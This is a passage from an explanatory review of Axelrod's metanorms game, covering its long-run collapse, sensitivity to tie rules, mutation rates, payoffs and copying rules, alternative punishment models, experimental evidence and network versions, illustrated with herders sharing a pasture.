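Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Techniques to Understand Computer Simulations*, explain that in such a chain, the long-run probability of a state equals the share of time that a single very long run spends in it. So if the 1,000 runs had settled down by the end, the 70 percent means that any one village would repeatedly lose and recover its norm, spending about 70 percent of its time in collapse. Galan and Izquierdo did see populations occasionally leave the collapsed state.

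The mathematics does not show when the starting population stops mattering. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, no test can prove that a simulation has run for long enough. A modeller can only find signs that it has not, such as different results from runs with very different starting populations. The tipping point of about four punishers in a group of 20 therefore still determines what happens in the first hundred generations.

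### Two stable states

Galan and Izquierdo next looked for evolutionarily stable states, again letting boldness and vengefulness take any value between 0 and 1. The norms game has only one, but the metanorms game has two.

One state is again complete collapse, which metanorms make even harder to leave because a player who starts punishing now has bystanders to punish as well. A lone punisher who punishes everyone it can loses 247 points per round on average by doing so, while each of the other players loses only 58.5 from being punished. As in the group with a single defector, punishers outscore the rest only if there are at least four of them.

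In the other state the norm is established. Suppose that everyone is fully vengeful (*V* = 1) and one player has boldness *b*. Per opportunity, that player expects to gain 3*b* from defecting and to lose 85.5*b*² to punishment. Each of the other players expects to lose *b* from the defections and *b*² from the cost of punishing them. If the player becomes slightly bolder, its own score changes at the rate 3 − 171*b*, and everyone else's at the rate −1 − 2*b*. Copying depends on relative scores, so extra boldness pays as long as the first rate is higher than the second. It stops paying when

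3 − 171*b* = −1 − 2*b*, which gives *b* = 4/169, or about 0.024.

A player with this boldness defects about once in 42 opportunities, and only when each other player has less than a 2.4 percent chance of seeing it.

Galan and Izquierdo mention in a footnote that this state is not a Nash equilibrium. A player that cared only about its own score would choose the boldness at which 3 − 171*b* = 0, or about 0.0175. If everyone did that, punishing would no longer raise a player's own score, because it does so only when the others' boldness is above 19/1,026, or about 0.0185. The norm is stable only because players succeed by outscoring each other, and a little extra boldness helps a player do that by lowering everyone else's scores.

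### How an established norm comes undone

The established norm is stable against a single player who changes strategy, but it is vulnerable at a nearby combination of strategies. Players punish defectors only because they risk punishment if they don't, and that risk depends on how visible the defections are.

Suppose Ida adds a cow in a place where each neighbour has a 1 percent chance of seeing it, and Jonas sees it. If he looks away, each of the 18 others has a 1 percent chance of noticing, so he can expect to lose 18 × 9 × 0.01 = 1.62 points even if all of them are fully vengeful. He would lose 2 points by confronting Ida, so he does better to look away.

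In a restrained group, nearly all defections are like this one, because players with low boldness defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen. Let everyone have boldness *B* and be fully vengeful. A player who becomes more vengeful pays more for punishing defectors, at a rate of 19*B*², and loses less to metapunishment, at a rate of 1,026*B*³. The change also affects each of the others, who lose 4.5*B*² because this player punishes them more often, but save 12*B*³ because they have less reason to punish this player. Vengefulness therefore pays in relative terms only if

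−19*B*² + 1,026*B*³ > −4.5*B*² + 12*B*³,

which means that *B* must be above 14.5/1,014, or about 0.014. The stable boldness of 0.024 is above this threshold, but not by much. If boldness slips below 0.014, the less vengeful players start to gain on the others.

The threshold then rises, because lenient players also punish fewer bystanders. For a group with average vengefulness *V*, it is 14.5/(1,188*V* − 174), or about 0.035 when *V* is 0.5 and 0.12 when *V* is 0.25. Once *V* is below about 0.16, vengefulness does not raise a player's score at any level of boldness. Eventually so few players punish that bold strategies spread, and the norm collapses.

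This calculation is only a rough guide to the program, in which boldness moves in steps of 1/7, so no player can have the stable value of 0.024. In an established norm, most players have a boldness of exactly zero, and the mildest possible mutant has a boldness of 1/7, about six times the stable value. If one such mutant appears in a fully vengeful group, a bystander who never punishes loses about 0.16 points on average each time the mutant has an opportunity to defect, while one who always punishes loses about 0.02. Mild violations therefore tend to push vengefulness back up, so most of the decline in vengefulness has to happen while nobody is defecting.

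When nobody defects, everyone scores zero, and vengefulness makes no difference to anyone's success. It can still change through random drift, in which some strategies leave more copies than others by luck. Galan and Izquierdo found that vengefulness can drift so low that the population is already on the path to collapse when somebody finally defects. On the pasture, this would be a village where no one has added a cow for years. Some families would no longer confront a neighbour who did, but nobody could tell which families, and none of them would have suffered for it.

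### A tie rule that changes the result

Axelrod's article leaves unclear how many copies each player gets when everyone scores zero, and this affects how fast vengefulness drifts. The standard deviation is then also zero, so under his copying rule every player qualifies both for two copies and for none.

When all players scored the same, Galan and Izquierdo's program gave each of them two copies and then deleted half of the resulting 40 players at random, so about a quarter of the strategies lost both copies. The two researchers warned in a footnote that handling ties differently could change the long-term results significantly.

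Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having tied players leave one copy each. They thought it made little sense to double everyone, since the rule is meant to favour players who do better than others. In their example of the original rule, a single generation without defections reduces average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55. With their version, 128 of 1,000 runs had collapsed after a million generations, or 13 percent instead of nearly 70.

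Both ways of handling ties are defensible, and we can't tell which one Axelrod used. The claim that metanorms usually fail in the long run therefore depends partly on a programming choice that has no obvious counterpart in a real village. The finding that they sometimes fail is much more reliable, because it holds under both rules.

### Fewer mutations, more collapses

When Galan and Izquierdo cut the mutation rate from 1 percent per digit to 0.1 percent, or about one mutation every eight generations, the norm collapsed sooner and the collapse was harder to reverse. Mahmoud and colleagues read the results as showing a collapse after about 25,000 generations instead of 300,000.

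Drift explains this. At Axelrod's mutation rate, some player's boldness mutates about every other generation. The resulting defections expose players who have stopped punishing, and vengefulness recovers. At the lower rate, about 17 generations pass between such mutations, so vengefulness has more time to drift. Once the norm has collapsed, the lower rate also makes it less likely that mutation will produce several punishers at about the same time.

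The pattern does not continue at still lower mutation rates. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, ran the game 1,000 times for a million generations at each of two rates. At 0.1 percent, 40 percent of the runs collapsed, compared with none at 0.01 percent. In a smaller series with ten runs per rate, collapses peaked at 80 percent of runs at a rate of around 0.5 percent. They did not explain this relationship.

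The 1,000 runs may have had no collapses simply because they had too few mutations. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a million generations contain only about 12,000 mutations, the same number as 10,000 generations at Axelrod's rate, and his version of the game rarely collapses that early. The tie rule may also matter. If tied players leave exactly one copy each, vengefulness does not drift between mutations, so a longer wait for the next bold mutant does not weaken the norm. Any state can still follow any other, so the norm must eventually collapse, and the lack of a collapse in these runs is not evidence that it is permanent when mutations are rare.

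Mahmoud and colleagues also switched mutation off. Nearly all of these runs ended with high vengefulness, but some also ended with high boldness, so players kept breaking the rule and punishing each other for it. This happens when the most vengeful players in the starting population are also bold. They outscore the cautious but lenient players, and without mutation, restraint cannot return. The outcome was set in the first generation, and running the game longer did not change it. This can be worse than collapse. If everyone were fully bold and vengeful, each player would lose 120.5 points per round, compared with 16 in a complete collapse.

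### Other ways of copying success

Axelrod wanted successful strategies to spread, and many rules would achieve that. Galan and Izquierdo tried three others that they considered equally faithful to his idea:

- In a random tournament, the program picks two players at random and copies the one with the higher score, and it does this 20 times.
- In a roulette wheel, each player's chance of being copied is proportional to how far its score lies above the lowest score.
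- In average selection, everyone at or above the average leaves two copies and everyone below it leaves none, after which the program restores the number to 20 at random.

The results varied a good deal with the selection rule. Under the random tournament, the norm soon collapsed, and the population was almost certain to be in that state in the long run. Galan and Izquierdo attributed the differences to how much each rule leaves to chance. Under Axelrod's rule, players with middling scores leave exactly one copy each, so the population changes slowly. All three alternatives leave more to chance, so the population can more easily lose its vengefulness through random drift.

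The 2015 article by Mahmoud and colleagues adds two rules under which players stay in the game and copy each other's strategies. When players copied the single highest scorer, the norm was in place after 100 rounds of copying but had collapsed after a million. Mahmoud and colleagues compare this to a class in which one student gets the best mark by cheating undetected. If everyone copies the cheat, most will probably do badly in the next exam. When players instead copied a random player with an above-average score, the norm was still in place in every run after a million rounds.

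The second rule draws on several successful players, so one lucky strategy cannot take over immediately. It may also avoid drift, because when all scores are equal, nobody is above average and there is nobody to copy. Real people probably do something in between, since they notice who is doing best but also have several neighbours to learn from. The norm's survival depends on the learning rule, but these experiments do not establish which rule is closest to how herders learn.

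A study with shorter runs can easily miss this later collapse. In *The evolution of metanorms*, an independent replication, Prietula and Conway (2009) agreed that five runs of 100 generations were too few for stable results. They used 100 runs of 1,000 generations, with a copying rule that could combine one successful player's boldness with another's vengefulness. Metanorms greatly reduced defection, and they concluded that a norm can "evolve and survive". They considered 1,000 generations enough because the results had stopped changing much by then. But Galan and Izquierdo's runs also looked settled at that stage, long before most of them collapsed.

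In all of these versions, every player can watch and punish every other. Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011) found in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks* that results also depend strongly on who is connected to whom.

### Does the long run matter?

Galan and Izquierdo anticipated the objection that societies change too quickly for the long-run behaviour of a fixed model to tell us much about them, and they gave three replies. First, a generation in the model has no fixed length, so nobody can say how many generations correspond to the short or long term in a real society. Second, short runs can show whether metanorms delay a collapse, which in their view hardly requires a model, but only long runs can show whether metanorms prevent one. Third, modellers often cannot know whether the long run will be informative until they study it.

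The first reply is weaker than it looks. Even if herders reconsidered their strategies every day, which is surely too often, a hundred generations would last a little over three months and 300,000 would last more than 800 years. In that time, the herders' payoffs, numbers and livestock would change, and probably the pasture too. If Axelrod's payoffs and copying rule were right, a village could reasonably rely on its metanorm without planning for a collapse centuries away.

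The second reply is partly fair. Axelrod claimed that metanorms can prevent defections, but in his own model they often only postpone them. Still, delaying defections by several centuries would be quite an achievement for an institution, and without a model it is not obvious that metanorms could do so.

Modest changes to the model make the collapse happen much sooner, which is the more serious problem for Axelrod. With one-tenth as many mutations, it came after about 25,000 generations, or 68 years at one generation per day. With different payoffs, it came even sooner.

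### Milder metapunishment

Axelrod set the penalty for ignoring a violation as high as the penalty for committing one. A player can lose up to 3,078 points to metapunishment in a round, about a thousand times what it can gain by defecting.

Galan and Izquierdo thought this unrealistic. They quoted Yamagishi and Takahashi's 1994 observation that people may grumble at someone who arrives late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about it. They therefore divided both metapunishment payoffs by ten, so that metapunishment took 0.9 points from the bystander and 0.2 from the player who imposed it.

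The norm quickly collapsed and did not recover. Metapunishment does not affect the best boldness in a fully vengeful group, which is still about 0.024. But the boldness above which vengefulness is advantageous rises tenfold, to 14.5/101.4, or about 0.14. Punishing is advantageous in a typical starting population, where defections are common and easy to see, but it stops being so as players become more restrained, well before their boldness falls to 0.024. Collapse is therefore the only stable state left.

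Mahmoud and colleagues thought it obvious that the norm would fail, because players still lose 2 points by punishing a defector but only 0.9 from a single metapunishment for doing nothing. They suggested that a wider gap between what the punisher loses and what the punished player loses might have helped instead. The failure is a little less obvious than they suggest, because a bystander can face up to 18 metapunishments for the same lapse. In a fully vengeful group, if a violation has an even chance of being seen, someone who ignores it can expect to lose 8.1 points, about four times what they would lose by punishing the defector. Mild metapunishment from many players would therefore be enough to enforce a norm against open violations, but it fails against the hidden ones, which are the only violations left in a restrained group.

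This experiment is stronger evidence against Axelrod's conclusion than the million-generation runs, because it does not depend on a very long run and its milder payoffs better reflect how people treat bystanders in ordinary life.

### A stronger temptation to defect

Galan and Izquierdo also predicted from their formulas that the norm would be more secure if players had more to gain by breaking it, which they found very counterintuitive. They tested this by raising the temptation payoff from 3 to 10 and leaving everything else as Axelrod had it. The norm then became established in almost all runs and lasted for the full 200,000 generations. They report very similar results when they made punishment of defectors milder instead.

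With a temptation of 10, the stable boldness solves 10 − 171*b* = −1 − 2*b*, giving 11/169, or about 0.065. Players defect about once in 15 opportunities instead of once in 42. Vengefulness still becomes advantageous at a boldness of 0.014, so the stable state is now well above that threshold. The extra defections give vengeful players regular opportunities to catch those who see a defection and don't punish it.

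The effect is just as clear if boldness can move only in steps of 1/7, as in the program. In a restrained group where vengefulness is drifting down, with a temptation of 3, a player with a boldness of 1/7 does better than the others only once average vengefulness has fallen to about 0.36. That is close to the level, roughly 0.25, at which players stop benefiting from punishing even mild defectors. With a temptation of 10, the bolder player gains an advantage when average vengefulness is still about 0.92. Small violations therefore appear as soon as enforcement slackens, while there are still plenty of players to punish both the defectors and the bystanders who ignore them.

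For the pasture, this suggests that a grazing limit may last longer if herders are often tempted to exceed it than if they hardly ever think of doing so, although they would also break it more often. The prediction holds only up to a point, since a large enough temptation would make defection worthwhile even for a herder whom all the neighbours punish.

More importantly, Galan and Izquierdo added that frequent violations keep vengefulness high only if players who are willing to punish defectors are also willing to punish bystanders who don't. Axelrod's model guarantees this by using a single trait for both. Without a strong link between the two, they thought the norm was unlikely to last under any payoffs, because second-order free riders would do better than enforcers.

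## Whether punishing violators and punishing non-punishers must go together

In Axelrod's metanorms game, a single trait determines both whether a herder punishes someone for grazing an extra cow and whether he punishes others for ignoring it. Axelrod called this link "the trick" and warned that without it "the system could unravel". He defended it by guessing that the violations that anger us most are probably also the ones we least like to see others tolerate. Galan and Izquierdo also thought that a norm needs the link to last. But the norm persisted when Prietula and Conway removed the link from their own simulation in 2009.

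### How the norm would unravel

Suppose players have three traits instead of two: boldness, vengefulness towards defectors, and metavengefulness, the probability of punishing someone who ignored a defection. Suppose also that everyone in a village is ready to punish both defectors and those who ignore defections.

Karin's successors can safely give up metapunishment first. Each time they let a bystander off, they keep 2 points, and nobody punishes them because the chain of punishment ends with them. If Karin had punished Jonas, he would have lost 9 points, but that would have lowered the average score of the 19 other players by only about half a point. She would have lost 2 points herself and fallen about 1.5 points behind that average.

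As average metavengefulness, *M*, declines, Jonas is less likely to be punished for looking away. When each neighbour has a 10 percent chance of seeing the cow, looking away becomes the better choice once *M* falls below about 0.12, well before it does for a cow in plain view. Confronting the owners of well-hidden cows therefore stops being worthwhile first. But vengefulness is a single probability that applies to every violation a player sees, so as less vengeful strategies spread, players confront fewer owners of visible cows too.

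The decline then accelerates. Each player who stops punishing defectors is one more bystander for the remaining metapunishers to punish, so their scores drop further and their numbers fall faster. Eventually hardly anyone punishes defectors either, and boldness rises again as it did in the norms game.

The first step is the weakest part of this argument. As long as nearly everyone confronts defectors, there are hardly any bystanders, so a player willing to punish them loses almost nothing. With an average vengefulness of 0.9 and an average boldness of 1/7, a player who punishes every bystander it notices loses about a quarter of a point per generation. Selection that weak can take a very long time to remove a trait, and mutation may restore it in the meantime.

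### Who punishes Karin?

The villagers could try to stop the unravelling by punishing Karin when she lets Jonas off. But then somebody has to punish those who let Karin off, and so on without end. Prietula and Conway list several critics of metanorms who raised this or a related problem. Ostrom wrote in 1990 that "the process unravels at both ends", and the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd objected in 2001 that a metanorm only moves the problem to a higher order. Elster doubted the evidence, because few people had documented such punishment. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) still called the regress a key limitation of metanorms.

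Punishing does become less of a burden at higher levels. Karin can fail in her duty only if Ida adds a cow, Jonas sees it and does nothing, and Karin notices. This happens less often than Ida adding a cow, so players would seldom have to punish people like Karin, and would seldom find out who was still willing to do it.

Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed another solution in 1992. Their "moralistic" players cooperate, punish anyone who doesn't, and punish anyone who fails to punish. This strategy can be evolutionarily stable, but it combines the two kinds of punishment by definition, much as Axelrod's single trait does. It can also stabilize almost any behaviour, whether or not the group benefits.

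The sociologist James Coleman gave an example in which punishing violators and punishing non-punishers take almost the same form. Investment bankers in London might refuse to deal with anyone who has broken their code of ethics, and with anyone who deals with such a person. Coleman thought this would be hard to maintain unless the community was very close and its members had very similar interests.

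### Linking punishment to restraint

In *Evolution of Norms without Metanorms* (1994), Yamagishi and Takahashi linked vengefulness to cooperation rather than to metapunishment, which they left out. Cooperative players were therefore also the ones who punished.

Axelrod's norms game shows why this can work. Let each player's vengefulness equal 1 minus its boldness, and let the whole group have boldness *B*. If one player becomes slightly bolder, its own score changes at the rate

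3 − 171*B*(1 − *B*) + 19*B*².

The last term is new: a bolder player now punishes less and so saves enforcement costs. Everyone else's score changes at the rate

−1 − 2*B*(1 − *B*) + 4.5*B*².

The first rate is lower than the second whenever *B* is between about 0.024 and 0.90. A group that starts at *B* = 0.5 therefore becomes less bold until *B* is about 0.024, the same level as in the metanorms game. Its vengefulness is then about 0.98. Players also can't lose vengefulness unpunished, because losing it makes them bolder, and the others punish boldness.

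Assuming that people who follow a rule also enforce it solves the problem by ruling out second-order free riders, who follow the rule but don't punish violators. Such people seem common enough in real life, and a single one who joined a group of punishers would do better than the others. The assumption is at least simpler than Axelrod's, since it requires only this link between following a rule and enforcing it.

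### Prietula and Conway's separate traits

Prietula and Conway tested Axelrod's warning by giving their players a separate trait for punishing non-punishers and leaving the rest of the game unchanged. They again ran it 100 times, for 1,000 generations each, and compared the final populations with those from their linked version.

Average boldness, vengefulness and the number of defections did not differ significantly between the two versions, but metavengefulness ended up about 40 percent lower than vengefulness. Prietula and Conway concluded that the norm can hold without linking the two traits, and that separate traits allow more efficient and effective enforcement.

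The single-group runs only partly support this. Players in them defected about as often as before, so enforcement was no more effective. The claim that it is more effective comes from other runs, with two unequal groups. The claim that it is more efficient rests on players being less willing to punish bystanders, which saves little in a group with hardly any bystanders.

Still, the formulas suggest that the norm can survive with much less metavengefulness than vengefulness. In the linked game, a player who becomes more vengeful also has to pay for punishing bystanders. With separate traits this expense disappears, and vengefulness raises a player's relative score whenever

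*M* > 14.5/(1,014*B*).

At an average boldness of 1/7, a metavengefulness of about 0.10 is enough.

The random population at the start of a run also favours the norm. As in Axelrod's game, its players lose far more points by never punishing defectors than by always punishing bystanders. Selection therefore raises vengefulness much faster than it lowers metavengefulness. Once nearly everyone punishes defectors, there is almost no selection pressure on metavengefulness.

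The unravelling Axelrod described can pause for a while, but 1,000 generations are too few to show whether it stops permanently. Prietula and Conway compared only the final generations, so they could have got the same result whether metavengefulness was stable or slowly declining.

Mutation may explain why metavengefulness was 40 percent lower than vengefulness. Under random mutation, a trait that doesn't affect anyone's score averages about one half over time. If vengefulness in these runs was around 0.85, a level 40 percent lower would be 0.51. The level of metavengefulness may therefore reflect mutation rather than what the norm needed. The copying rule could also have helped, because mixing traits from two successful players makes it harder for one family of second-order free riders to take over with its whole strategy intact.

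It is also unclear how easily players notice a bystander. Prietula and Conway's list of parameters has a separate random number for this, but their appendix reuses the one drawn for the defection. If their program drew a new number, Jonas could ignore a well-hidden cow and still be quite likely to get caught. He would lose 81*M* points on average however well Ida had hidden the cow, and the hidden violations that undermine Axelrod's norm would no longer be a problem.

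Finally, the result probably depends on harsh metapunishment. If both metapunishment payoffs are divided by ten, as in Galan and Izquierdo's milder version, the metavengefulness needed at a boldness of 1/7 rises from 0.10 to about 1, its maximum. Prietula and Conway left other payoffs for later work. Their experiment shows that separating the traits need not quickly destroy the norm, but Galan and Izquierdo could still be right about the long run.

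### Paying for punishment in advance

Metapunishment has trouble surviving partly because nobody can tell who would punish until somebody breaks the rule. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) had players pay for punishment beforehand, so anyone who had not paid was visible even if everybody followed the rule.

In their model, random groups of five from a population of 100 play a public-goods game. A contributor gives up 1 point, which is tripled and divided equally among the four others. If everyone contributes, each player earns 2. Some contributors are peer punishers, who pay 0.7 after the game to fine a free rider 0.7. Others are pool punishers, who pay 0.7 into a fund before the game starts. Each free rider then loses 0.7 for every pool punisher in the group. With second-order punishment, contributors who have not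 paid into the fund are also fined.

Without second-order punishment, a contributor who does not pay into the punishment fund in a group with four pool punishers earns 2 while they earn 1.3, so others will copy her. With second-order punishment, she is fined 2.8 and ends at −0.8. In a group of peer punishers, a contributor who would never punish anyone earns 2 like everybody else, and nobody has reason to suspect her.

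Players mostly copy those who earn more, and occasionally try another strategy at random. Sigmund and colleagues calculated how common each strategy would be in the long run if players always copied success and experimented very rarely:

- Without fines for non-payers, pool punishers make up only a seventh of the population. With such fines, they take over almost completely.
- Peer punishers make up about 94 percent with or without second-order punishment, when there is no fund to compete with them.
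- When both kinds compete, peer punishers win if there is no second-order punishment, and pool punishers win if there is.

Pool punishers pay into the punishment fund even when there is nobody to fine, so they earn 1.3 each, while a group of peer punishers would earn 2 each. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability. In their simulations with peer punishment, second-order free riders occasionally spread and allowed defectors to invade, and cooperation had to start again.

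All of this requires that players can stay out of the game, which earns them 1 point whatever the others do. When free riders dominate, staying out is the better choice. Once most players have left, a few contributors can do well together, and punishers get a new chance to establish themselves. If everyone has to take part, free riders win in the long run under both systems. This limits how well the model applies to a pasture, because herders who depend on the grass cannot leave, though those with another source of income may be able to.

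A prepaid fund is also a realistic arrangement. The herders could hire a warden and fine anyone who refuses to help pay the wages. Sigmund and colleagues point to similar schemes among Ostrom's cases, which include high mountain meadows. They also report that the first laboratory experiment on punishment in a public-goods game, which Yamagishi ran in 1986, used a fund. But the fund does not fully escape the regress, because somebody has to collect the money and impose the fines honestly. Sigmund and colleagues leave open how the fund comes about and who monitors the people who run it.

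### Punishment that pays for itself

In Axelrod's games, defectors don't respond to punishment, so a punisher can never benefit by changing a neighbour's behaviour. That benefit is surely one of the main reasons people punish. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, built a model in which punishers can gain it.

Each agent has a probability of cooperating by default and a probability of punishing a free rider, and these two traits evolve separately. Each agent also remembers who has punished it, and always cooperates when one of those agents is in its group. A cooperator loses 1 point and gives every member of the group between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on the run. A punisher loses 1 point and takes only 0.9 from the free rider, so an agent cannot get ahead of a free rider by punishing it.

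Krasnow and colleagues simulated groups of 5 to 25 agents in 6,000 runs of 10,000 generations each. Punishment and cooperation both evolved when cooperation was valuable enough or agents met often enough. In one run with groups of five and a benefit of 0.8, agents came to punish about 20 percent of free riding and to cooperate by default about 90 percent of the time. At that rate, a free rider had a 59 percent chance of being punished by at least one of the four others. In groups of 20 with the same benefit, agents punished only about a tenth of free riders, but the cooperation rate was still at least 90 percent.

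Suppose a free rider would have cooperated 90 percent of the time anyway, will meet the punisher another 50 times, and always cooperates after being punished. The punisher gives up 1 point to punish and gains 50 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 4 points from the extra cooperation. The gain is smaller if someone else's punishment has already made the free rider more cooperative, which helps explain why the willingness to punish stays modest.

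As a check, Krasnow and colleagues repeated all the runs with agents who could not remember who had punished them. Willingness to punish then fell almost to zero in nearly every setting. In the example with groups of five, default cooperation also fell, to 2 or 3 percent.

Second-order free riders can exist in this model, but they don't take over. One reason is that agents compete for offspring against a population much larger than their own group. In the runs with groups of five, that population had 250 members, so a punisher who helped four companions still gained on most of its competitors. Axelrod's herders compete only with the neighbours who share the benefit. Changing the groups every round also helps punishers, because a punisher benefits whenever it meets the free rider it reformed, while any particular bystander benefits only if it is there too. Agents evolved to punish less when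 groups were fixed, as they would usually be on a shared pasture.

Krasnow and colleagues found no correlation within populations between an agent's willingness to cooperate and its willingness to punish. Their model therefore needs neither Axelrod's link nor Yamagishi and Takahashi's. However, it requires free riders to give in to anyone who has punished them even once, and never to retaliate.

| Model | Why punishers survive | Response to punishment | Can players stay out? |
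|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | Others punish bystanders, and one trait governs both kinds of punishment | None until the next generation | No |
| Prietula and Conway | Others punish bystanders, with a separate trait for doing so | None until the next generation | No |
| Sigmund and colleagues | The fund fines those who don't pay into it | Players copy those who earn more | Yes |
| Krasnow and colleagues | Free riders cooperate when their punisher is present | Immediate and lasting | No |

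None of these models allows antisocial punishment, in which players punish someone for following the norm.

### Do people punish non-punishers?

The laboratory evidence is mixed. Sigmund and colleagues mention experimental support for their view that peer punishment is a poor basis for second-order punishment. Three other experiments, in which players could both reward and punish each other, suggest the same. Players supported those who rewarded cooperators, either by rewarding them in turn or by punishing people who gave no rewards. But they did not reward punishers or punish non-punishers. They also did not approve of punishers more than of non-punishers, even when the non-punishers were clearly unwilling to use sanctions to support cooperation.

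In a public-goods experiment with several stages of punishment, Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) found that players did punish those who had failed to punish others. But players also took revenge on people who had punished them, and this revenge reduced contributions by more than punishing non-punishers raised them. Axelrod's game leaves out revenge. Ida can't retaliate if Jonas punishes her, so he needs to fear only those who would punish him for doing nothing.

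Prietula and Conway cite experimental evidence that second-order punishment can also restrain people who punish high contributors. However, some second-order punishment in that experiment was misdirected, and the overall increases in contributions and efficiency were small and not statistically significant. In a similar game, Kamei and Putterman found that opportunities for higher-order punishment raised both cooperation and efficiency under some conditions.

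A more recent experiment with students in India and the United Kingdom gives clearer support to Axelrod's guess. Third parties watched a prisoner's dilemma and could punish the players, and in some versions they could then punish each other. In both countries, third parties punished others in their role who had failed to punish a defector. The British students enforced the norm more strongly overall but relied on each other to punish, while the Indian students punished more when other third parties were present.

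The setting may explain part of the difference between these results. A third party whose only task is to judge others clearly neglects a duty by not punishing, while a player in a public-goods game can reasonably think that contributing is enough. A herder is more like the player, unless the village has appointed him to watch the pasture.

Cross-cultural researchers use "metanorm" more broadly, for any informal rule about how to respond to violations, including a rule to leave violators alone. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (Désilets, Brisson and colleagues, 2026) asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to everyday violations, such as someone swearing at a daycare centre. On average, participants chose to do nothing 73 percent of the time, to gossip 12 percent, to make a disparaging remark to the violator 10 percent, and to avoid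 the violator 5 percent.

Participants then guessed how other people would react to 22 new situations and saw a real answer each time. The researchers had selected the answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same kind of punishment. When participants returned to the original situations, they chose that punishment more often. The estimated probability of gossip rose from 2.6 to 6.0 percent among those who had mostly seen gossip. Among those who had mostly seen confrontation, the probability of confronting a violator rose only from 1.0 to 1.6 percent. (These estimates come from a statistical model, so they differ from the simple averages above.)

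These are small changes in what people said they would do, and 293 of the 314 participants were women. But the changes suggest that willingness to punish can spread by example, without anyone punishing bystanders or knowing how well the punishers fared. Axelrod's copying rule excludes this, since his players copy only successful strategies.

People could also learn to look away from the same example. Désilets and colleagues report that in a survey of 57 countries by Eriksson and colleagues (2021), people in 26 considered verbal confrontation the more appropriate response to a violation. In Canada and the United States, people generally thought it more appropriate to do nothing than to punish. In a village where people shared this view, Jonas might face more disapproval for confronting Ida than for ignoring her extra cow.

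## Networks, limited observation and learning (2003 to 2017)

People can disapprove of Jonas for confronting Ida or for ignoring her cow only if they know what he did. In Axelrod's game, any other player might find out, even one who, like Karin, didn't see the cow.

Axelrod's players also inherit the exact boldness and vengefulness of successful players, although nobody can observe these dispositions directly. Mahmoud and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that his copying rule needs somebody who knows every score and can add or remove players. They wanted to use metanorms in file-sharing networks and groups of wireless sensors, where nobody has that power, as is also true on a pasture.

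These assumptions may be tolerable for 20 herders in one village. Suppose 1,000 herders share a large pasture and each sees only the ten nearest. Ida's extra cow still eats grass that all the others could have used, but only ten people can confront her. If Jonas is one of them and doesn't confront her, only herders who can see both him and Ida can punish him for it. There may be several of them or none, depending on who lives near whom.

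### An early test with 2,000 players

In 2003, Sobkowicz ran a modified metanorms game with 2,000 players, each linked to between about 5 and 20 others. He used circles in which players were linked to their nearest neighbours, networks with random links, and small-world networks, which are circles with a few links redirected to distant players.

Only the first neighbour to notice a defection could punish it, with a penalty of 20. If a player has *N* neighbours with vengefulness *V*, the expected penalty is

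20 × (1 − (1 − *V*)^*N*).

With a vengefulness of 0.2, this comes to 13.4 for a player with 5 neighbours and 19.8 for one with 20. Breaking the norm for a temptation of 15 would therefore be worthwhile with 5 neighbours but not with 20. When Sobkowicz required two or three neighbours to act together, players broke the norm for even smaller gains.

The number of neighbours mattered a good deal in his simulations, but the kind of network hardly mattered. Enforcement also depended on whether players lost less by being vigilant than the 3 they lost in metapunishment for neglecting it. When vigilance reduced their payoff by 2, players stayed fairly vengeful. When it reduced their payoff by 5, vengefulness fell, and many players broke the norm even when the temptation was well below the penalty.

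Sobkowicz treated metavengefulness as a separate trait, which fell to zero when every agent was linked to every other. The norm could still survive in that case, because a single mutant willing to metapunish could metapunish anyone in the population, whereas on a network it could metapunish only its neighbours.

### Triangles of acquaintances

Galán and colleagues kept closer to Axelrod's rules. They placed 50 players on a network where each defection hurt all the others, as an extra cow would, but players could punish only those they had a link to. A metapunisher needed links to both the defector and the bystander. Karin can therefore punish Jonas for ignoring Ida's cow only if all three know one another.

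The effect on Jonas's incentives follows from the earlier formulas. Let each player have *k* neighbours, and let *t* be the number of pairs among those neighbours who also know each other. In a fully vengeful group with boldness *B*, a player who always punishes defectors pays

*kB*²

per round for doing so, and a player who never punishes them loses

6*tB*³

to metapunishment. (With 20 players who all know each other, *k* is 19 and *t* is 171, which gives the 19*B*² and 1,026*B*³ of the original game.) More neighbours mean more defectors to confront, but only more triangles mean more people who can punish a bystander.

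If players compare their scores with their neighbours' scores, the stable boldness is 4/(9*k* − 2). At that level, vengefulness is an advantage for a player with 10 neighbours only if at least about 21 of the 45 pairs of neighbours know each other. With 20 neighbours, about 117 of the 190 pairs must know each other, so doubling the number of neighbours raises the required number of pairs more than fivefold. On a circle where everyone knows the five nearest players on each side, 30 of the 45 pairs know each other, which is enough. If 50 players have ten random acquaintances each, only about nine of the 45 pairs know each other, which is too few.

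Galán and colleagues reached the same general conclusion from their own equations. For a given number of neighbours, more triangles make a stable norm more likely, and for a given number of triangles, more neighbours make it less likely. They then tested this on 6,000 networks, including random, small-world and scale-free ones, running the game for 50,000 generations with Axelrod's payoffs and mutation rate. In a scale-free network, a few players, called hubs, have many links and most players have only a few. Players copied someone in their own neighbourhood and were more likely to copy those with higher scores.

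Galán and colleagues counted the norm as established when average boldness was at most 1/7 and average vengefulness at least 6/7, and as collapsed when boldness was at least 6/7 and vengefulness at most 1/7. The populations spent almost all their time in one state or the other. In the three networks that the researchers describe in detail, the norm was collapsed 95 percent of the time in one, half the time in another, and 5 percent of the time in the third, where it was established for the other 95 percent.

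On average, triangles and neighbours had the predicted effects. But the norm also took hold in some sparse networks where, according to the equations, it should not have. Galán and colleagues suspect that a few players who happened to be closely connected started the norm there and it then spread. For the large pasture, this suggests that a grazing norm might begin in one close-knit hamlet even if the herders as a whole barely know each other.

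### Seeing the cow for yourself

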